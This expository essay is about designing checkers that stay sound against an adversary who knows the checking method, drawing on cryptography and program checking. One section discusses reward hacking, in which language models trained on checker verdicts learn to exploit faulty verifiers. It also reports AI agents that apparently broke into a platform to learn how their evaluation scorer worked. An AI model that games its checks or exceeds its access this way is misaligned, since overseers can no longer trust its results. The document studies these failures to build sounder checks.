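# Checkers That Withstand an Adversary Who Knows the Checking Method but Not the Test Instances

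## What is checked, and what the adversary knows

A checker is a procedure that takes a piece of work, the submission, and returns one of two verdicts: accept or reject. Test suites do this for programs, proof checkers for mathematical proofs, and answer keys for exam papers. Most checkers work fairly well when the submitter is trying to do the job. Fewer work against an adversary who cares only about being accepted and has read the checker's source code, but doesn't know which tests it will run. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have known how to build a few checkers that withstand such an adversary. The problem has become pressing for AI developers, who now train models on the verdicts of automatic checkers.

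Software testers call such a procedure a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes an older classroom usage, in which the oracle was the expected result, or a reference program that produced it, and testing meant comparing a program's output with that result. Barr and colleagues define an oracle more broadly, as a function that takes a record of what someone did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The "oracle problem" is that for many programs nobody has such a function. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote about the extreme case, which she called non-testable programs, where no oracle exists or the right answer is too hard to work out in practice. The obvious example is a program written to find an answer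 that nobody yet has.

The word "oracle" can mislead slightly, because outside testing it means something that is always right. Barr and colleagues call that the ground truth oracle, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. They use it to define soundness and completeness. A test oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general it cannot be both. When Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that "a verifier is not an oracle" in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers in AI training, they mean that an actual checker is software with faults of its own.

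As testers define it, an oracle judges a single run of a program, so somebody still has to pick the inputs for that run. A checker of programs can therefore go wrong either by judging runs too leniently or by using inputs that are too easy to predict.

### The game

Cryptographers reason about adversaries by writing down a game and asking how often the adversary can win it. For a checker, the game has four steps.

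1. The owner publishes the scheme, meaning everything about the checker except the random choices it will make for this particular check.
2. The adversary reads the scheme and hands over a submission, which nobody may change afterwards.
3. The checker draws its key, the secret random choice that fixes the test instances (the particular inputs, questions or challenges on which it will try the submission).
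4. The checker tries the submission on those instances and returns its verdict.

The adversary wins if the checker accepts a wrong submission, which is called a false acceptance. A submission is wrong if it fails the owner's own standard. If the checker tests for less than that standard, there is a specification gap. The submission must come before the draw, a rule known as "commit, then challenge", because if the checker drew its instances in the open before receiving the submission, the adversary could tailor the work to them.

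Write V(s, k) for the verdict on submission s under key k. The soundness error of the scheme is then

ε = max over wrong s of Pr over k [ V(s, k) = accept ].

Here, ε is the probability that the checker accepts the wrong submission most likely to pass. This probability is taken only over the checker's random choices, and it doesn't depend on how clever the adversary is or how many wrong submissions people usually send in. Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, describes this kind of guarantee for interactive proofs, where the party supplying the proof is untrusted and an invalid proof passes with a "tiny but nonzero probability". The checker must also accept correct submissions always or nearly always, since a checker that rejects everything has ε = 0 but is useless.

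Soundness error is a worst case, whereas the false-positive rate that most papers on AI checkers report is an average over whatever incorrect responses a model happens to produce. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability that the checker rewards a response given that the response is incorrect. A checker that makes no random choices accepts a given wrong submission either every time or never, so its soundness error is either 0 or 1, and it can be 1 even when the false-positive rate is 0. One mathematics checker in the survey accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. This fault would barely raise the false-positive rate on a question set with few answers that large, but anyone who has read the code can use it to get a wrong answer accepted on every such question.

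Adversaries fall into three cases according to what they know before submitting. An uninformed adversary knows the task but nothing about the checker. A scheme-aware adversary knows the full scheme but not the key or the test instances. A fully informed adversary knows both the scheme and the instances. Resistance to an uninformed adversary is little reason to trust a checker, since source code leaks and people change jobs. Cryptographers therefore routinely assume a scheme-aware adversary, following Kerckhoffs's principle. A fully informed adversary is harder to stop, and the formula must then measure how often the checker draws a key k for which some wrong submission s passes, since the adversary can choose s after seeing k.

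People often call an adversary who has read the code "white-box". In work on language models, the term usually refers to access to the model. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls its detection method black-box because it needs no access to a model's weights, activations or reasoning traces. In the game above, a white-box adversary has access to the checker's code, whether or not it has access to any model's weights.

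### A contractor's sorting routine

Suppose a company orders a routine that sorts lists of whole numbers, and pays the contractor if the checker accepts it. The contractor has read the checker and doesn't want to write a sorting routine. *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014), on the programming site F# for Fun and Profit, introduces the site's stock character for this role, a lazy and often malicious programmer who will write anything that passes the tests.

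The company's first checker contains a handful of fixed lists along with their sorted versions. The contractor copies these into a lookup table and returns junk for every other list. On the site, the same trick defeats a test of addition. Given four sums to get right, the developer writes a function that recognises those four pairs of numbers and returns 0 otherwise. Publishing more cases only makes the table longer. The verdicts on individual runs are all correct, because every expected answer is correct and the comparison is exact. But the test instances are part of the scheme, so a contractor who is scheme-aware is automatically fully informed. Programmers know a milder form of this point. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states, for AI training, that passing all the public unit tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct.

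So the company draws its lists at random after delivery, which defeats the lookup table. But it no longer has stored answers, and computing them would take a trusted sorting routine, which is what it is trying to buy. It therefore tests only a property of the output, that no element is larger than the one after it. The contractor then delivers a routine that returns an empty list whatever the input. This passes because an empty list has no two elements out of order. In F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, such a routine passes on a hundred random lists in a row.

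*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants and keeping those that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a broken sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg passed these tests by making the program return an empty list every time.

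The checker can verify a sort by testing that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same elements as the input, repeats included. A list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement, so an output that passes both tests is the sorted list. Checking only order and length is too weak, because the contractor can repeat the first element and return 1, 1, 1 for 1, 2, 3. To test for the same elements, F# for Fun and Profit first tried generating every rearrangement of the input and looking for the output among them, but ten elements already give 3,628,800 candidates, and the program never finished. Crossing off matching elements one at a time is fast and doesn't require another sorting routine. A contractor who knows all of this checker's code but none of its test lists has to deliver a program that sorts whatever lists the checker draws.

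Random lists alone don't defeat the adversary if the feature that decides the verdict is the same every time and visible in the code. An earlier check on the same page also used random lists. It added the smallest integer the computer can represent to the end of a list and sorted the result. Then it sorted the original list and put that integer at the front. The two results had to match. A routine that does nothing fails this check. But the developer from hell sees the special number in the code and writes a routine that moves it to the front if it is last and otherwise leaves the list unchanged. This routine passes the check on a hundred random lists without sorting any of them.

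The example also shows why it matters whether the submission is a single output or a system for later use. If the company only wants one particular list sorted, the order test and the same-elements test are sufficient and need no key. Their soundness error is zero even against a fully informed adversary, who gains nothing from knowing the list in advance except more time to sort it. If the company wants the routine itself, for lists it will meet next year, it can apply the same tests to each output, but the hundred test lists must stay secret, because a contractor who learns them can go back to the lookup table and pass.

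Checking a system also requires defining "wrong". A routine that mishandles one list in a billion is strictly wrong, but it will almost always pass a hundred random tests. Under this strict definition, any checker that relies on those tests has a soundness error close to 1. A useful bound needs a tolerance, such as counting a routine as wrong only if it fails on at least one list in a hundred, with lists weighted by how often they will come up.

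### An adversary without intent

Like GenProg, the adversary need not intend to cheat. The case that now gets the most attention is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on a checker's verdicts. The name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the DeepSeek-R1 model made the approach popular. The model being trained produces several answers to a problem. A program compares each one with a reference answer, or runs it against unit tests if it is code, and returns 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

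A small calculation shows how training can lead a model to cheats without a deliberate search for them. In the common variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, the algorithm scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. Suppose that, of eight answers to a hard problem, seven are honest failures and one is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The wrongly accepted answer therefore scores about +2.6, and each honest failure scores about −0.4. The training step pushes the model towards the wrongly accepted answer, exactly as it would towards a correct one.

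Helff and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether the checker is to blame. Their tasks describe some trains and ask for a general rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that only asks whether the rule gives each train the right label will also accept a plain list of which trains go east. They trained two copies of one base model with the same procedure and different checkers. Under the label-only checker the model drifted into listing, and the gap between its apparent and its real success kept widening from the middle of training on. The other checker renamed all the trains and cars before applying the submitted rule, which leaves a real rule intact and makes a list useless, and there the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers a single family of logic puzzles, but the comparison is tight, since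 only the checker differed. (The renaming presumably works only while the new names are unpredictable. A submission that listed the old and the new names together would satisfy both versions of the task.)

Exploiting a checker's faults does not require a language model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 study, planted realistic faults in checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls. Plain search and a very simple reward-driven optimiser were enough to exploit them, producing behaviour with high reward and low correctness.

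Whether training exploits a fault depends a good deal on how consistently the fault rewards wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that a weak test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every attempt, whereas random errors tend to average out. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a planted fault rewarded wrong answers for containing the word "python", and the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A fault that fired only half the time went unexploited. Some consistent faults also go unexploited. In Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests, also in the survey, the training reward rose misleadingly while accuracy on fresh problems did not change. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

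Training therefore does not fit neatly into any of the three adversary types. The model starts out uninformed, since nobody shows it the checker's code, but it submits repeatedly, and each verdict it receives carries some information about the scheme.

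## Secret methods and secret keys

The assumption that the adversary has read the scheme comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble.

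Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping the apparatus secret, that is, the tables, codebooks and machines that put a cipher into practice. The French army of the time used a codebook, and he thought this alone was reason to condemn its system. Even if every clerk was loyal, a codebook held by many people could be lost in any engagement they took part in. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a cipher that it could teach openly in its military schools, even if neighbouring countries copied it. The key stays secret, and his third requirement is that correspondents can remember it without written notes and change it whenever they like.

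Claude Shannon made the principle precise in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, together with the probability of choosing each key. It then assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", so the enemy has the whole family and all the probabilities, and lacks only the key that the sender chose. This is the scheme-aware adversary of the previous section. A cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended reader. Likewise, if a checker uses a fixed list of tests, an adversary who knows the method knows every test.

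Shannon expected readers to object that real code-breakers often don't know which system they are facing. He answered that doubt about the method can count as part of the key. If the enemy is unsure which of three familiar ciphers produced a message, the choice among them is an extra part of the key with three possible values. The secrecy of a method can therefore be measured in bits, as keys are. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the possibilities. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, while hiding which of three ciphers is in use adds at most 1.6 bits. Shannon also argued that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run realistic, since the enemy will eventually find out even a completely new system.

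Shannon proved that a cipher can be mathematically unbreakable even when its method is public and only the key is secret, provided there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Kerckhoffs had believed this was impossible.

### What a key has that a method lacks

Keeping a key secret is very different in practice from keeping a method secret, even though the enemy must not learn either one.

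Anyone can count the possible keys, but because the owner draws one at random, studying the owner's habits doesn't help an adversary guess it. An adversary can make educated guesses about a method, though, because people design methods for reasons and often adapt them from earlier designs. A key is also short, so few people and devices need to hold it, whereas every copy of the equipment contains the method, and everyone who worked on the method knows something about it.

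A key can also be specific to one use. Kerckhoffs pointed out that an enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. If each check of a submission has its own key, a leak compromises only that check. Finally, a key is easy to replace. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, takes the real meaning of the second requirement to be that the secret should be whatever is easiest to change if it gets out. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the rule to security systems in general, which should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace.

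Kerckhoffs wrote that the ability to change keys is essential, but that an army in the middle of a long campaign would be wrong to count on doing it. If the owner never changes the key, it becomes less secure over time, much as a secret method does.

### A secret cipher and an open one

NXP Semiconductors made the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for opening office doors and paying for public transport, including on London's Oyster system. The card and the reader each use a cipher called CRYPTO1 to check that the other holds the same 48-bit key. NXP kept the cipher's design secret, and nobody outside the company published it for 14 years.

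In 2008 two teams described how they had recovered the cipher. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, started from the chip. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, polished the chip away layer by layer and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip contains several thousand logic gates but only about 70 kinds, so once the team had marked examples of each kind, software could find the rest. They then looked for the 48-bit register they knew the cipher needed and traced the wiring around it.

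The second team, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, worked from the radio traffic. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) describe a device they built for about €40 that could pose as a card. They changed single bits of what it sent and watched how the reader's encrypted reply changed. They guessed some details from Hitag2, another NXP product whose cipher was already on the internet, and used what Nohl's group had made public. NXP asked a court to stop them from publishing, but according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, the judge ruled against the company on 18 July 2008.

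The cipher's key was so short that an array of 64 reprogrammable chips could try every possibility in under 50 minutes. Flaws in the design also let Garcia and colleagues recover a key in less than a second on ordinary hardware, after a genuine card reader had tried once or twice to authenticate a card. Replacing the keys therefore gave no protection, and replacing the cipher would have meant replacing the roughly 200 million cards in use.

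A MIFARE card is a simple checker. It sends the reader a random number as a challenge and accepts the reader if the answer is right. One of its faults was that the random numbers came from a 16-bit register that restarted from the same state each time the card powered up. Nohl and colleagues controlled the timing and got the same challenge every time. A test suite that generates its inputs from a seed in its own source code has the same fault, since anyone who reads the code can work out the tests in advance.

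By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open competition. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a cipher and required them to publish the design. They publicly attacked one another's candidates until 2000, when NIST picked Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Over the next two decades researchers published many attacks on weakened versions of AES, but none that recovers a key from the full cipher in practice. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe such public vetting as essential before a cipher goes into wide use, even in products whose design the manufacturer otherwise keeps secret.

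The comparison is not entirely fair to NXP. The cryptographic part of its chip used about 400 gates, while the smallest AES circuit then known needed 3,400. Cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. Some of the weakness therefore came from a limited budget, and publishing the design would not have lengthened the key. But Nohl and colleagues judged that resetting the random-number register was completely unnecessary, and it took extra circuitry. An outside reviewer might well have caught this before NXP shipped the cards. In a talk, Nohl (2008) concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run, and that the lack of peer review does harm later.

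### Fifty questions from five hundred

A checker's scheme corresponds to the cipher in Kerckhoffs's second requirement. The checker meets that requirement if its soundness error stays small after the owner publishes everything except the key. A secret draw with many possible outcomes does not by itself guarantee this.

Suppose an examiner publishes a bank of 500 questions with their answers. For each exam the examiner draws 50 of them at random and keeps the selection secret until the candidate sits down. The number of possible exams is

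C(500, 50) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁶⁹ ≈ 2²³⁰,

so the draw hides about 230 bits. AES keys start at 128 bits, and nobody can search through even that many. Yet a candidate who has memorised all 500 answers passes every exam that the examiner could possibly draw.

The examiner wanted someone who understands the subject, so a candidate who has only memorised the answers is a wrong submission. In the notation of the previous section, V(s, k) = accept for every key k when s is a table of 500 memorised answers, so the soundness error is 1. The key's 230 bits of entropy don't prevent this, because the candidate can pass without guessing the key.

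A code-breaker, by contrast, needs the particular key that the sender used. Shannon remarks that a cipher gets its secrecy only from the other keys that the sender might have chosen. For a checker, the other tests it might have chosen help only if preparing for all of them is harder than doing the job honestly. Here, a table with 500 rows covers them all. In the sorting example, however, there are 10⁶⁰ lists of twenty numbers between 0 and 999, and no contractor can store the sorted version of each.

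Hiding the draw still makes cheating harder. If the examiner announced the 50 questions in advance, a candidate would need to memorise only 50 answers instead of all 500. Secrecy can also catch a candidate who memorises only some of the answers. If a pass requires full marks, a candidate who has memorised 450 answers and can't answer the other 50 questions passes about one exam in 260.

A checker that judges a system on a sample must draw the sample secretly, but secrecy protects the checker only if the adversary can't prepare for all possible instances at once and the verdict on each instance is sound. The empty-list routine passed on any number of random lists because the verdict on each list was unsound.

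The examiner might respond by keeping the whole bank private. The exam then works much better for a while, because the candidate can't memorise the questions from a published copy. But a private bank has few of the advantages of a key and, apart from the random draw, most of the faults of Kerckhoffs's codebook. People wrote the questions, so other people can guess what they are like. The bank is also long and repeatedly reused, and replacing it means paying someone to write 500 new questions.

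### Why assume that an AI system knows the scheme

A checker's method is unlikely to stay secret when the checker is used on AI systems. Researchers publish benchmarks and scoring code so that others can repeat their results, and developers train later models on web text that includes this material. Even if the method is unpublished, training a model on the checker's verdicts reveals some of it. A model may also actively search for the method. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

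An owner who wrongly assumes that the model knows the scheme wastes some effort on unnecessary protection. The opposite mistake is more serious, because the owner may have been accepting bad work since the scheme leaked and may not know when that happened.

### What hiding the method can do

Hiding the method has some value. Hall and colleagues, who argue for openness, concede at the outset that this intuition is correct in a technical sense. If an owner has built in every good protection and also keeps the design private, an attacker must first work out the design. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection. Secrecy kept even CRYPTO1's design unpublished for 14 years, and as one layer among several, it delays attackers and makes their work harder.

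Kerckhoffs also left room for secret methods. His six requirements are for a system that an army will use indefinitely, and he thought many ingenious arrangements would do for a brief exchange of letters between a few people. The equivalent checker would be one that a small team uses once and then discards.

The main drawback of hiding the method is that outsiders can't report its faults. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry when the official in charge of coded correspondence was away. A staff officer read it without the key within a few hours, and the minister learned that the cipher was weak. Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny, though. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the faults found.

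Hall and colleagues think that computer security gives little guidance on publishing the metric an AI system optimises, and they know of no good parallel in security research. The metric often stands in for what the system's owners really want, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Publishing it can therefore make the system less useful. I suggest the difference is the specification gap, since anyone who reads an imperfect metric can see where it departs from its purpose and exploit that, whereas a sound cipher gives its readers nothing to exploit. Hall and colleagues don't conclude that owners should hide their metrics, because outsiders need to see a metric to examine the system properly for bias.

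*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), by contrast, argues for keeping the method secret when a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. If applicants knew the model and the scoring rubric in detail, they could tailor their applications to the model instead of improving the science. The paper therefore proposes running both inside an enclave, a region of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The processor signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model, the rubric and the prompt template. An outside auditor compares this hash with the one the agency published when it adopted the policy. Further hashes tie each application to its scores. An applicant who appeals can get confirmation that the agency used the declared rubric and didn't alter the scores, without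 seeing the rubric.

This addresses a common complaint about secret methods, that the owner can quietly change them, but it does much less to prevent applicants from learning the rubric. The enclave hides the rubric from the cloud provider, but the officials who wrote it still know it. Bicakci accepts that applicants could infer something from the pattern of funding decisions. They may learn more from their own results, because the model produces a score and a written justification for each part of the rubric, and an agency that passes these on reveals part of its method. Bicakci also allows the agency to use an open-weight model, which applicants could download and practise on. Some weaknesses can be exploited without inside knowledge. A study Bicakci cites found that language models' scores for proposals vary systematically with framing, length and signs of the applicant's institution.

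Still, it is hard to say what the agency should do instead, because nobody has a sound check for scientific merit that it could publish. It must choose between an imperfect rubric that applicants can read and one they can't. The hidden one is better while it stays hidden, and in Bicakci's design a human panel still makes the final decision. The agency could estimate how much it relies on secrecy by giving the rubric to a few volunteers and seeing how far they can raise a weak proposal's score without improving the research.

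## Checks that hold when the method is public

Unlike scoring grant applications, many mathematical and computing tasks have sound checks that an owner can publish. The simplest of these checks need no secret.

### Certificates

Suppose a submitter claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. Without help, a checker would have to search for a divisor, but if the submitter supplies 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying them. The pair is a certificate, a piece of text that exists only if the claim is true and that a checker can test quickly. The soundness error is zero even against a fully informed adversary, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 have a prime product. The checker must also confirm that both numbers are greater than 1. Otherwise, it would accept 1 and 8,053 as proof that 8,053 is not prime, although 8,053 is prime.

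Programs can supply certificates along with their answers. The slides for a talk called *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* show why they should, using an example from Mathematica 4.2, a commercial mathematics system. When asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, it returned 2, and when asked for the largest, it reported that the problem was unbounded. The slides cite a 1995 proposal that programs should justify their answers in a way that users can easily check. Here the correct answer was "no solution", which a program could justify by subtracting the first equation from the second to get 0 = 1.

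Many true claims have no known certificate. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. The renumbering is a certificate that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic.

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, show that a checker gains nothing by asking questions if it makes no random choices. The submitter, whom this literature calls the prover, can work out every question in advance and hand over a transcript of the whole conversation, which is itself a certificate. Requiring a soundness error of exactly zero has the same effect. To go beyond certificates, a checker must ask random questions and tolerate a small chance of being fooled.

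### Multiplying matrices

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check that shows how much randomness can buy. It tests whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B, without multiplying them. Take

A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[2,0],[1,2]].

The true product is [[4,4],[10,8]]. An adversary claims that it is C = [[4,4],[10,9]], with one wrong entry.

The checker flips a coin for each column to get a vector r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. There are only four possible vectors.

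| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | accept |
| (1,0) | (4,10) | (4,10) | accept |
| (0,1) | (4,8) | (4,9) | reject |
| (1,1) | (8,18) | (8,19) | reject |

The check misses this error half the time, and no wrong matrix of any size passes more often. If C is wrong, the difference between C and the true product has a nonzero entry, say in column j. If every coin flip except the one for column j is held fixed, changing that flip changes the result for the entry's row, so at most one of its two values can hide the error. With 20 independent vectors, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

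The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while checking the product with one vector takes at most three million, or 60 million for all 20 vectors.

The adversary can list every possible vector. Unlike the memorised question bank, this list doesn't help, because the adversary must submit one matrix and every wrong matrix fails on at least half the vectors.

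An adversary who knows which vector the checker will draw can get a wrong matrix accepted. With r = (1,0), the comparison checks only the first column, so the adversary can put anything in the second, and the matrix [[4,−7],[10,1000]] passes. Using 20 vectors on 1,000 × 1,000 matrices doesn't help if the adversary learns all 20 beforehand. Each row of errors then has to satisfy only 20 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which leaves a vast number of wrong matrices that pass every time. The vectors need to stay secret only until the adversary has handed over C and can't change it.

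### Checking a program by calling it

Freivalds's check fits one problem. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed a general notion, the program checker. Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to compute, and let x be the input whose answer the user wants. The checker flips coins, and may call P on other inputs as well as x. Mori and Itoh (1994), in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, give the definition as two conditions:

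1. If P is correct on every input, then for any x the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 2/3.
2. If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker outputs "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3.

Both probabilities are over the checker's coin flips alone. The second condition covers every program P, so the soundness error is at most 1/3 even if P's author has studied the checker. Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict reduces this error as far as the user likes. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Blum's original version, in which the user picks a number k and both probabilities are at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

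The definition does not specify a verdict for a program that is right on x and wrong elsewhere, so the checker may return either one. It would also allow a checker to run another, correct program for the same problem and compare the answers. To rule this out, Kompella and Adleman require the checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time P spends answering its calls.

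Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism shows how this can work for a problem with no known efficient algorithm. If the program answers that two graphs are isomorphic, the checker uses it to find a renumbering that turns the first graph into the second. The checker attaches a distinctive tail of extra points to point 1 of the first graph, then tries the same tail on each point of the second until the program answers that the graphs still match. Repeating this for every point gives a complete renumbering, which the checker can test directly. If no point in the second graph produces a match, the program has contradicted an earlier answer.

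If the program answers that the graphs are not isomorphic, the checker proceeds as follows:

- It picks one of the two graphs by a coin flip and shuffles its numbering at random to get a new graph H.
- It asks the program whether H is isomorphic to the first graph.
- It rejects if the answer doesn't match the coin, and otherwise repeats, up to k times.

A correct program always passes, since H matches the first graph only if H came from it. Suppose the program is wrong and the graphs are isomorphic. For example, each might be three points in a row, with point 2 in the middle of one and point 3 in the middle of the other. After shuffling, the middle point is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, whichever graph the checker started from. H therefore contains no information about the coin, and the program's answer matches the coin only half the time. The chance of passing k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, and extra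 computing power or a copy of the checker's code doesn't improve it.

An "accept" applies to only one answer, and Arora and Barak suggest that "instance checking" would be a more accurate name. Blum and Kannan proposed building checkers into the software, so that every answer gets its own check with fresh random bits. This makes the limitation less serious for an owner who worries about what a program will do next year. The contractor who sold a lookup table in place of a sorting routine would gain nothing by passing the acceptance test, because the routine's first wrong output in service would fail its check.

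Some checkers rely on an assumption that an adversary can break. Mori and Itoh require the program to be static, so its answer depends only on the current input, not on earlier calls. Although the graph checker doesn't need this assumption, because remembering past calls doesn't help a program guess a new coin flip, Kompella and Adleman's checker for modular exponentiation, the central operation in the RSA cipher, does. It first tests that the program gets most powers right, then uses those powers to check the answer the user wants. Suppose the program returns 5 for 3⁴ modulo 7, where the right answer is 4. The checker asks for 3² and 3⁶ and gets the correct values, 2 and 1. It rejects the answer because 5 × 2 is 3 modulo 7, not 1. But a program that kept track of its calls could answer correctly throughout the first stage, then return 3 for 3⁶ and pass the check.

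The speed advantage of that checker is also mainly theoretical. Its running time grows far more slowly with the exponent than the time needed to compute the power, but it repeats its tests many times. For a 2,000-bit exponent and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the published repetition counts require more multiplications than computing the power directly. However, Kompella and Adleman give versions that need less work for many practical cases.

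Not every function has a checker, at least under standard assumptions about computational difficulty.

### Coins that everyone can see

The graph checker hides its coin toss because a program that could see which graph the checker had shuffled would give the matching answer every time. In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that other proofs can avoid this secrecy. Any claim that a prover can establish in k rounds against a checker with private coins also has a proof, at most two rounds longer, in which the checker tosses all its coins where the prover can see them.

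For graphs, their method turns the question of whether two graphs are isomorphic into a counting problem. The set to be counted contains every numbered graph that a prover could get by renumbering either original. If each original has six points and no symmetries, it has 6! = 720 different numberings. The set then has 720 members if the originals are isomorphic, because both produce the same numbered graphs, and 1,440 if they aren't. To show that the originals aren't isomorphic, the prover therefore has to convince the checker that the set is large.

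The checker publishes a random hash function, which here sorts graphs into 4,096 numbered bins, and a randomly chosen bin number. The prover must produce a member of the set that falls in that bin, along with the renumbering that shows it belongs to the set. With 720 members, the prover can succeed in at most 17.6% of rounds, because in the rest the bin contains no members. With 1,440 members, Arora and Barak's bound guarantees that the prover can succeed in at least 26% of rounds. If the checker runs 1,000 rounds and accepts when the prover succeeds in at least 211 of them, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

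The prover sees every coin the checker has tossed and still can't produce a graph that doesn't exist. But Arora and Barak point out that for any fixed hash function that compresses its input enough, somebody could choose a set whose members all land in the same bin. The prover's claim determines the set, so the checker must draw the function after the prover has committed to the claim. This is "commit, then challenge" without any lasting secret. In the standard terms, the prover is Merlin, who can see every coin that Arthur, the checker, has already tossed but can't predict the next one.

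The open version is harder for an honest prover, who must search for a graph in a particular bin instead of telling two graphs apart. It also rejects some correct claims, although a more elaborate version avoids this.

### Sum-check

The sum-check protocol uses public coins to verify a sum that may be far too long for the checker to add up. The claim is that a polynomial g in n variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, adds up to K over all 2ⁿ combinations. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so the numbers form a field with p elements. If g has degree d, the soundness error is at most

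n × d / p.

For g = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃ with p = 101, the true sum over the eight combinations is 8, but the adversary claims 9.

In the first round, the checker asks for the sum with x₁ left as a variable, which gives a polynomial in X. The correct polynomial is h(X) = 4X + 2. Since h(0) + h(1) = 2 + 6 = 8, sending it would expose the false claim that the sum is 9. The adversary therefore has to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, such as s(X) = 5X + 2.

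The checker now draws a random number a between 0 and 100 and announces it. If a = 10, then s(10) = 52, so the adversary must defend the claim that g, with x₁ set to 10, sums to 52 over the remaining variables. The true sum is h(10) = 42, so this claim is also false, and it has one fewer variable. When a single variable is left, the checker evaluates g itself and rejects.

The adversary escapes detection only if the random number chosen in some round is a point where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places, so the chance of this in each round is at most d/p, where p is the prime modulus. Here d is 2 and p is 101, so the chance over three rounds, one per variable, is at most 6 in 101, or about 6%. With a prime near 2⁶¹, this bound falls to about 3 in 10¹⁸.

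An adversary who knows in advance that a will be 10 can get the false claim accepted. It can send the polynomial s(X) = 89X + 61. Modulo 101, s(0) + s(1) = 9, which matches the false claim, and s(10) = 42, which is the correct value at 10. The claim that remains after that round is true, so the adversary can defend it honestly in every later round.

Sum-check can also count the solutions of a logical formula. The formula is rewritten as a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so summing the polynomial over all true/false assignments gives the number of solutions. A prover can then convince a checker that a formula has no solutions, which is another claim with no known short certificate. In 1990 researchers extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

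### Replacing the coins with a hash function

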